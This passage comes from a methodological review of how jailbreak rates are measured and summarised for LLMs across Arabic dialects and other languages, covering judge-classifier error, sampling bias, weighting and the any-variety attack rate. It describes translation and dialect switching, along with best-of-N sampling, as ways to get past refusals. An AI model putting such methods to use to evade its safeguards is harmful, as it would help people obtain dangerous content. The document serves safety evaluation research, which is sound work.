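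Karnak's rate ranges from 0.8% to 19.8% depending on the judge. PolyGuard also reverses the ranking, making Karnak the safest of the three models and ALLaM the least safe. Abdelnasser and colleagues still consider it a robust result that ALLaM is the safest, but say the order of Fanar and Karnak depends on the judge. PolyGuard disagrees with the other judges on both ALLaM's position and the order of Fanar and Karnak, but this is weak evidence against their results. PolyGuard found only 41 of the 610 harmful responses, and its accuracy was 59.0%, when labelling every response safe would have given 57.6%.

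A judge can assess responses poorly even in a language it officially covers. PolyGuard's training data includes Arabic, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that such classifiers rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. The majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because two weak judges can outvote a better one.

Counting "controversial" responses as harmful at least doubles the rate for each model. It adds 2.9 percentage points for ALLaM, 5.0 for Fanar and 10.7 for Karnak, which is more than the largest dialect shift in each model. It can also create or remove a difference between models. In Standard Arabic, Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R both have a rate of 5.6% with controversial responses included, but 2.9% and 4.1% without them.

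People also find this middle category difficult. The two experts agreed on 85.8% of responses with two labels, safe and unsafe, but on 78.1% with three. Qwen3Guard's accuracy of 84.7% is therefore close to the experts' rate of agreement with each other, although its accuracy is measured against the settled labels.

The dialect gap also changes with the judge. For Qwen 3.8, the table shows the jailbreak rate in each dialect minus the rate in Standard Arabic, in percentage points, with every prompt counted equally.

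| Judge | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, including "controversial" | +1.1 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| PolyGuard | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The apparent agreement between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 that Moroccan is the riskiest dialect is weaker evidence than it looks, because they flagged mostly different responses. Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.0% of the responses to Moroccan prompts and Qwen3Guard flagged 3.6%, but the majority vote flagged only 0.9%. The majority vote would include any response that both judges flagged, so Qwen3Guard passed at least two-thirds of the responses that Llama Guard 4 flagged.

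### Why the sample does not give a specificity for the whole benchmark

Putting Qwen3Guard's results on the 1,440 responses into the formula would not reliably correct the published rates, because its specificity in that sample doesn't hold across the benchmark. It wrongly flagged 153 of the sample's 830 harmless responses, a specificity of about 82%. At that specificity, even a completely safe model would have a jailbreak rate of about 18%. ALLaM's rate was 4.4%, so the specificity on its responses must be much higher, probably at least 95%.

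The sample gives a misleading specificity because the team aimed to draw about half of it from responses that at least one judge had flagged. Harmful responses are rare, and this method found enough of them to test the judges, but it also brought in far too many false alarms.

In an invented example of the effect, a single judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and researchers then check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones.

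| | All 1,000 responses | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and harmful | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged but harmless | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged but harmful | 18 | 1 |
| Unflagged and harmless | 882 | 49 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 97% |
| Specificity | 96% | 71% |

The sample makes specificity look too low and sensitivity too high, because it includes half of the flagged responses but only one in 18 of the others. Qwen3Guard's 89.0% is probably too high for the same reason, though the size of the error is unknown. The researchers could correct for this by weighting each sampled response by the number of responses it represents.

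Other validation samples have the same problem. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports about 94% agreement between its judges and people, but it checked equal numbers of responses that the judges had labelled harmful and harmless.

### Judging Arabizi and dialect prompts

Zbib and colleagues used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard to decide whether responses were refusals, which is a different task from recognising harm. It was right on 88.7% of the 300 responses they checked. Its accuracy was between 87.5% and 95.0% for Standard Arabic, Egyptian, Levantine and noisy text, but only 77.5% for Arabizi. These percentages would fit groups of 40 responses. If the groups were that size, the true accuracy for Arabizi could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

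A judge error rate of 22.5% is too small to explain the largest drops in refusal, such as the 63-point fall in Qwen 3B's refusal of harmful prompts (H) between Standard Arabic and Arabizi. Llama's H fell by only 10.5 points, and judge errors could account for all of that drop.

For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani and colleagues had one person relabel 242 of the responses that GPT-5.2 had judged. The annotator and GPT-5.2 agreed on 77.7%, which gives a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.44. The κ is low because they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance.

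The 54 disagreements matter because GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 of the seven models' 3,500 responses. Since it missed harmful responses more often than it flagged harmless ones, the published rates of 0.2% to 4.6% are probably too low. The ranking is also uncertain. Fanar 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, differ by only two responses.

Some judges have done better in other languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a κ of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and native speakers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, GPT-5 agreed with people on an average of 93.4% of responses across ten languages. *IndicSafe*, however, found a κ of only about 0.64 for GPT-4o. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges more reliable on overt harms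 such as violence than on bad financial advice. Even 93.4% agreement leaves an error rate of 6.6%, which is larger than any average dialect shift in *SalamahBench*.

### Most responses were in Standard Arabic

Even if Qwen3Guard judges responses in dialects such as Egyptian or Moroccan less accurately, this would have affected few of its *SalamahBench* labels, because 98.5% of the labelled responses were in Standard Arabic.

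The language of a response can affect how a judge labels it. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses in their original language and again after machine translation into English, with the same instructions. The share it labelled harmful rose from 49.3% to 58.7% in one language and from 48.7% to 51.3% in another. Translation may have changed the responses themselves, but the first increase is about six times Fanar's dialect shift. Because the Arabic models answered nearly everything in Standard Arabic, the comparison between dialects largely avoids this problem.

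ALLaM wrote 13 of the sample's 15 responses in Moroccan Arabic. If the sample included equal numbers of ALLaM's responses to prompts in each variety, and all 13 answered Moroccan prompts, about one in six of its answers to those prompts was in Moroccan. ALLaM's Moroccan shift was less than one point, so errors in judging these responses could change its direction. The sample contained no responses from Qwen 3.8, so it is unclear how often that model answered in dialect.

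The judge's accuracy can also vary with the prompt's dialect even when every response is in Standard Arabic. A model that only partly understands a request in Moroccan Arabic may give a vaguer answer, which is harder to classify than a clear refusal or detailed instructions. Some judges also read the prompt, such as PolyGuard, whose instructions are to assess the user's request along with the response. Abdelnasser and colleagues report their judges' accuracy by category of harm but not by the variety of the prompt, although the sample has 240 responses for each variety.

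The formula shows how much the judge's accuracy would have to change to create the reported gaps. If Qwen3Guard has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98% in Standard Arabic, a fall in specificity to about 96% in the dialects would produce Fanar's whole average shift, and a fall to about 91% in Lebanese would produce Karnak's 5.1-point increase. Karnak's 16.5-point increase on weapons in Lebanese would require specificity to fall to about 67%, meaning that the judge wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless responses. Judge error could therefore plausibly explain Fanar's shift but is very unlikely to explain Karnak's increase on weapons.

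## How merging or splitting varieties changes a reported jailbreak rate

Even if the judge made no mistakes, researchers would still have a separate jailbreak rate for each variety. Most papers combine these rates into one or two headline numbers, and the result depends on how they combine them. With Karnak's rates from *SalamahBench*, a test of Arabic and nine other languages could report an average of 11% or 16%, depending on whether Arabic counts as one entry or six.

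### Five summaries

Suppose a test has N harmful requests, each in V varieties. Let s(i,v) be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to request i in variety v, and 0 otherwise. The jailbreak rate in variety v, r(v), is the average of s(i,v) over the N requests. The table gives five ways to combine these rates, and its last column applies them to Yong and colleagues' GPT-4 results in Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guaraní.

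| Summary | Formula | GPT-4, four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | Σ r(v) / V | 35.2% |
| Average weighted by prompts | Σ n(v) × r(v) / Σ n(v), where n(v) is the number of prompts in variety v | 35.2% |
| Average weighted by speakers or use | Σ w(v) × r(v), where w(v) is the variety's share of speakers or messages | about 39% |
| Worst variety | the largest r(v) | 53.1% |
| Any-variety rate | the share of requests for which s(i,v) is 1 in at least one variety | 79.0% |

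The first two figures are equal because every language had the same 520 prompts. The third uses rough numbers of native speakers (13 million for Zulu, 6 million for Guaraní, 4 million for Hmong and very few for Scottish Gaelic). The worst-variety rate is based on using one language, here Zulu, for every request. For the any-variety rate, the language can change from one request to the next, which is how Yong and colleagues model an attacker who picks the language to suit the prompt.

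When groups differ in size, counting every prompt equally can give a very different rate from counting every group equally. In *SalamahBench*, the varieties are equal in size but the categories of harm are not. Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R both have a rate of 5.6% in Standard Arabic when every prompt counts equally, but 10.3% and 4.5% when every category counts equally. Most of that difference comes from intellectual property, where Fanar 1 gave harmful answers to 54.8% of requests and Falcon H1R to 4.8%. That category is so small that it hardly affects the rates when every prompt counts equally.

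Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put equal weights and speaker weights into one formula. If p(v) is the number of speakers of a variety, its weight is

w(v) = p(v)^τ / Σ p(v)^τ

Setting τ to 1 weights each language by its number of speakers, setting it to 0 weights all languages equally, and values in between are a compromise. The formula was designed for scores in tasks such as translation, but it works equally well for jailbreak rates.

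Under the same formula, splitting Arabic into six languages with equal numbers of speakers multiplies its total weight relative to the other languages by 6^(1−τ). This factor is 6 at τ = 0, about 2.4 at τ = 0.5, and 1 at τ = 1. Averages weighted by number of speakers (τ = 1) are therefore the only ones in this family that do not depend on how finely a catalogue divides Arabic.

Weighting Arabic varieties by their number of native speakers would give Standard Arabic a weight of about zero, although many people write to chatbots in it. Weighting them by their share of user messages would be better, but outside researchers rarely have that data.

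Some benchmarks of language ability report more than one summary score. *GlobalBench* (2023) gives both a speaker-weighted and an equally weighted average, and *DIALECTBENCH* (2024) adds the lowest-scoring variety in each group of related varieties.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of jailbreak rates meaningful. It treats each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker makes, what the attacker can do, and how the researchers combine several attempts at one request.

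Their first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. In their example, a medical trial violates this condition by comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Comparing one model's average over six varieties with another model's any-variety rate also violates it, and a better judge or a larger test cannot fix that. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a good estimate of its probability. A judge that is less accurate in Moroccan Arabic violates this condition.

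One of their examples is a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. They generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, but generated only one response with the older method. If each independent try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time.

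Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak method in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, although the two studies used different judges.

Yong and colleagues make a similar comparison when they rank translation as equal to or better than the leading jailbreak methods. Their 79% success rate is based on four attempts at each request, one per language, while the 56% for the strongest adversarial prompt is based on only one.

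Zulu's 53% is a fairer match for the 56%, but it may slightly overstate translation's success, because the same prompts are used to pick Zulu as the most successful of the four languages and to measure its rate. The highest of several noisy rates tends to be one that chance has pushed up. If a model's true rate is 10% in each of six varieties, and a test uses a different set of 200 prompts for each, the highest measured rate will be about 12.7% on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by finding the variety with the highest rate on half of the prompts and measuring its rate on the other half.

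### Arabic as one language or six

In this example, a test covers Arabic and nine other languages, and the other nine have an invented average jailbreak rate of 10%. The Arabic rates are the averages over 11 categories of harm that Abdelnasser and colleagues report for Karnak: 21.5% in Standard Arabic, 24.1% in Saudi, 25.9% in Moroccan, 25.7% in Syrian, 26.6% in Lebanese and 24.8% in Egyptian.

If the test includes only Standard Arabic, the equal average over ten languages is

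(9 × 10% + 21.5%) / 10 = 11.15%

If it includes all six varieties but pools them as one language, Arabic's rate is 24.77% and the overall average is 11.48%. If it lists the six as separate languages, there are 15 entries, and the average is

(9 × 10% + 21.5% + 24.1% + 25.9% + 25.7% + 26.6% + 24.8%) / 15 = 15.91%

The table repeats the calculation for the other two Arabic-centric models. Its last row shows what six separate entries would give if each dialect had the same rate as Standard Arabic.

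| Treatment of Arabic | Karnak 1 | Fanar 2 | ALLaM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic only | 11.15% | 10.14% | 9.74% |
| Six varieties pooled as one language | 11.48% | 10.27% | 9.68% |
| Six separate languages | 15.91% | 11.07% | 8.71% |
| Six separate languages, no dialect gap | 14.60% | 10.56% | 8.96% |

Counting Arabic as six entries instead of one raises Karnak's average by 4.76 points. Of that increase, 3.45 points would remain even if the model's rate in every dialect equaled its rate in Standard Arabic, and the other 1.31 come from its higher rates in dialect. Attributing the whole increase to weak refusal in dialect would overstate that effect more than threefold.

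The extra 3.45 points come from Arabic's larger weight. Whichever way the test counts Arabic, the equal average is

R + W × (A − R)

where R is the average for the other languages, A is Arabic's average and W is Arabic's share of the entries. Splitting Arabic into six raises W from 10% to 40%, so it pulls the overall average towards Arabic's own rate. That is upwards for Karnak, whose Arabic rates are above 10%, and downwards for ALLaM, whose rates are between 5.8% and 8.3%. ALLaM's overall average falls from 9.74% to 8.71%, and about three-quarters of that fall is due to weighting. Fanar's Arabic rates are close to those of the other languages, so weighting matters less, and slightly more than half of its increase reflects a real difference between Standard Arabic and the dialects.

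The number of entries also depends on the choice of catalogue. Syrian and Lebanese share an ISO code, so a test that followed the codes would combine them, leaving five Arabic entries. If the combined entry had the average of their two rates, Karnak's overall average would be 15.2% instead of 15.9%. A test with an entry for each of the 28 Arabic codes and the same nine other languages would be about three-quarters Arabic. Karnak's average would then be 18.7% even if its rate in all 28 were 21.5%, the same as in Standard Arabic.

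An average weighted by prompts is the same whether the paper counts Arabic as one language or six. If all 15 entries have the same number of prompts, that average is 15.91%. But collecting more dialect data still gives Arabic more influence on the result. Without the dialect prompts, the average would be 11.15%.

Weighting languages by use instead keeps Arabic's total weight the same however many varieties the test distinguishes. Suppose a tenth of all messages are in some form of Arabic. With Karnak's rates, the overall average must lie between 11.15%, if all Arabic users write in Standard Arabic, and 11.66%, if they all write in Lebanese.

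### Adding a variety to the any-variety rate

Adding a variety to a test can raise or lower the average jailbreak rate, but it can only raise the any-variety rate or leave it unchanged. A request that already succeeded in one variety still counts as a success, and one that failed in every variety may succeed in the new one.

ALLaM's results on weapons show how much the two summaries can differ. Of 231 requests, 45 got a harmful answer in Standard Arabic. The appendix to *SalamahBench* gives the number of outcomes that changed in each dialect. In Saudi Arabic, 31 of those 45 requests no longer got a harmful answer, but 10 others did, so 24 requests got one in total.

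| Harmful answer in | Requests |
|---|---|
| Standard Arabic and Saudi | 14 |
| Standard Arabic only | 31 |
| Saudi only | 10 |
| Neither | 176 |

ALLaM's jailbreak rate is 19.5% in Standard Arabic and 10.4% in Saudi Arabic, so including Saudi Arabic in an equally weighted average lowers the reported rate to 14.9%. But the any-variety rate, which counts a request if it succeeds in at least one of the two, is 23.8% (55 of 231 requests). An attacker who can write both varieties can therefore succeed on more requests than one who writes only Standard Arabic.

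The any-variety rate can also rise when there is no dialect gap. Karnak's jailbreak rates for sexual content were equal in Standard Arabic and Lebanese, but some requests succeeded in only one of the two, so 33.1% succeeded in at least one variety. For weapons, the rate was 42.9% in Standard Arabic and 59.3% in Lebanese, and the combined rate was 68.0%.

Abdelnasser and colleagues do not report the share of requests that succeed in at least one of the six varieties, but their counts give a range for it. For ALLaM on weapons, each dialect adds between 6 and 20 requests to the 45 that succeed in Standard Arabic. The total is 65 if the dialect that adds the most covers every request the others add, and 106 if no two dialects add the same request, so the rate is between 28.1% and 45.9%. Narrowing that range would require the results for each prompt.

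It would be a mistake to fill this gap by assuming that the varieties are independent. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the separate rates, independence would give

any-variety rate = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

For ALLaM's six rates on weapons, this comes to 56.2%, well above the highest value possible given the counts. Some requests are much easier to get past the model than others, so successes in different varieties tend to occur on the same requests.

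The failures that Yong and colleagues found overlap across languages in the same way. If failures in each language were independent, the combined rate for the four low-resource languages would be 84.0%, compared with the 79.0% they found. For Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew, it would be 29.5%, compared with 21.9%. The five-point difference in the first group is fairly small, so GPT-4 often failed on different requests in different low-resource languages.

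Some of the rise in an any-variety rate comes from having more attempts. To measure how much the change of variety contributes, researchers would have to give the attacker the same number of attempts in a single variety. In *SalamahBench*, six different wordings in Standard Arabic would be a better control than repeating the identical prompt, because the team set the models to give nearly the same answer every time. If the six wordings produced as many successes as the six varieties, switching varieties would help an attacker no more than rephrasing does.

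### Why six versions are not six observations

Translating 8,270 prompts into five dialects gives 49,620 prompts but no new requests. If a model refuses the passport request in Standard Arabic, it will probably refuse it in Egyptian too, so the Egyptian response tells researchers less than a response to an unrelated request would. Counting repeated measurements as independent ones is an error known as pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for its effect:

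design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

m is the number of versions of each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two versions of the same prompt. To get the variance of the overall rate, multiply the variance calculated for independent responses by the design effect. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect. If all six versions of a prompt always had the same outcome, ρ would be 1 and the design effect would be 6, so 49,620 responses would give no more precision than 8,270 independent ones.

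Karnak's jailbreak rate over all the prompts and varieties was 19.8%. Treating the responses as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.35 points, but Abdelnasser and colleagues report ±0.6, which is about 1.7 times as wide. This implies a design effect of roughly 3 and a correlation of roughly 0.4 between related responses. The 49,620 responses therefore estimate the rate about as precisely as 17,000 independent ones would.

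Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar effect in MGSM, a test with 250 school maths problems in ten languages each. For an Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.86 points if all 2,500 questions counted as independent, and 1.62 points after allowing for the shared problems. Miller corrects the variance by adding a term for each pair of versions:

corrected variance = independent variance + (1/n²) × Σ (s − s̄) × (s′ − s̄)

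In this formula, n is the total number of responses, s̄ is the overall rate, and s and s′ are the outcomes of two different versions of the same prompt. The sum covers every ordered pair of versions for each prompt. When versions tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the variance grows.

Abdelnasser and colleagues get the same protection by resampling whole prompts. They draw 8,270 prompts at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and include all six versions of each prompt drawn. They recalculate the rates, repeat the process 20,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They draw separately within each category of harm, which keeps the mix of topics fixed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also resamples whole groups.

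*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a statistical model with a separate baseline for each group of related questions. This model assumes that any two questions in a group are equally correlated. That may not be true of Arabic dialects, because the Syrian and Lebanese versions of a prompt are probably more alike than the Syrian and Moroccan ones. Resampling whole prompts doesn't require this assumption. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that the usual corrections can fail in small tests, and it recommends a Bayesian model that takes the groups into account.

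Using the same prompts in two varieties gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them. A request that easily gets past the model in one variety tends to succeed in the other, so its difficulty largely cancels out when researchers subtract one rate from the other. ALLaM's jailbreak rate on weapons prompts was 9.1 points lower in Saudi than in Standard Arabic. The 95% interval for that gap is about ±5.3 points when responses to the same prompt are paired, and ±6.4 when the two sets of responses are treated as unrelated. Ignoring the pairing therefore makes the gap look less precise than it is, although it makes the overall rate look too precise.

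These intervals don't cover varieties that the test left out. Resampling prompts shows how the results might change with other requests in the same six varieties, but not how the model would respond in Tunisian or Iraqi Arabic. To generalise to other varieties, researchers would have to treat the varieties as the sample, and six is far too few. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrections to be reliable.

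### Moving dialects between resource tiers

Many papers report one average for high-resource languages and another for low-resource ones, so moving a variety from one tier to the other changes both averages. If Yong and colleagues had put Standard Arabic in the middle tier, as Deng and colleagues do with Arabic, the averages for both their high and middle tiers would have been lower.

| Tier (English excluded) | Arabic in high tier | Arabic in middle tier |
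|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 3.37% | 3.27% |
| Middle-resource | 8.27% | 7.35% |

Standard Arabic's jailbreak rate of 3.65% is slightly above the high tier's average and well below the middle tier's. Moving it from the high tier to the middle tier therefore lowers both averages, an effect statisticians call the Will Rogers phenomenon. GPT-4 appears safer in both tiers, although its responses have not changed.

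The change is larger when several dialects move together. Suppose a middle tier contains four other languages with an average rate of 10% and the six varieties of Arabic with Karnak's rates, which gives the tier an average of 18.9%. A low tier contains four languages with an average of 35%. If the researchers decide that the five dialects have too little text for the middle tier and move them to the low tier, the middle tier's average falls to 12.3% and the low tier's falls to 29.7%. The average over all 14 entries remains 23.5%.

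Moving varieties from the middle tier to the low tier lowers both averages only if their jailbreak rates lie between those of the two tiers. With ALLaM's rates, the Arabic dialects have lower jailbreak rates than either tier, so moving them would raise the middle tier's average from 8.1% to 9.5% and lower the low tier's from 35.0% to 19.3%. With rates like these, a paper could report a much smaller disadvantage for low-resource languages just by classifying Arabic dialects as low-resource.

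When a variety moves between tiers, the any-variety rate can only stay the same or fall in the tier it leaves, and can only stay the same or rise in the tier it joins. In the study by Yong and colleagues, moving Standard Arabic into the middle tier would have raised that tier's combined rate from 21.9% to at most 25.6%.

Regrouping varieties is a particular risk in comparisons over time. If one year's report includes Moroccan Arabic in a middle-resource "Arabic" category and the next lists it as a low-resource language, the tier averages will change even if the models do not. Publishing the rate for each variety lets readers regroup the results themselves.

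### Which summary answers which question

On weapons requests, whether ALLaM or Fanar is safer depends on the summary. The table shows their rates over the six varieties.

| Summary | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic only | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Equal average of six varieties | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| Worst variety | 19.5% (Standard) | 14.7% (Moroccan) |
| Any-variety rate | 28.1–45.9% | 21.6–40.3% |

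For a typical user, the average should be weighted by how much each variety is used. If people spread their dialect requests evenly over the five dialects, ALLaM is safer when less than about 21% of all requests are in Standard Arabic, and Fanar is safer above that. The equal average gives Standard Arabic a weight of one-sixth (17%), so ALLaM comes out slightly ahead, but the 0.3-point difference on 231 requests could easily be chance. An individual user needs only the rate for the variety they write in. Someone who writes in Egyptian would get a harmful answer to 7.4% of these requests from ALLaM and 14.3% from Fanar.

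Estimating a rate for typical users requires prompts that resemble what people ask, as well as suitable weights for each dialect. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that comparing a model's rates for different types of harm makes sense if the prompts come from real use, but not if a dataset's makers happened to write harder prompts for one type than for another. *SalamahBench* draws most of its prompts from existing safety datasets, so weighting its rates by even perfectly accurate figures on who writes in which dialect would not give the rate of harmful answers in everyday use.

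The any-variety rate is the right measure of the threat from a determined attacker, who can try every variety. It assumes that the attacker can write all six varieties, or use a translator that doesn't refuse, and can recognise which answer is useful. An attacker who has to choose one variety in advance would succeed no more often than the worst-variety rate. The published counts do not show which of the two models would have the lower any-variety rate, because their possible ranges overlap.

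A developer looking for gaps in refusal training should start with the separate rates. An average that weights each variety equally can indicate how well training covers the varieties as a whole, since widely used varieties don't outweigh rare ones, but it does not show where refusals are missing. To find those gaps, the developer needs to identify the worst variety for each type of harm. For ALLaM, it is Standard Arabic on weapons and Moroccan Arabic on intellectual property. More refusals in Moroccan Arabic might help with intellectual property, but the weapons gap calls for more work in Standard Arabic.
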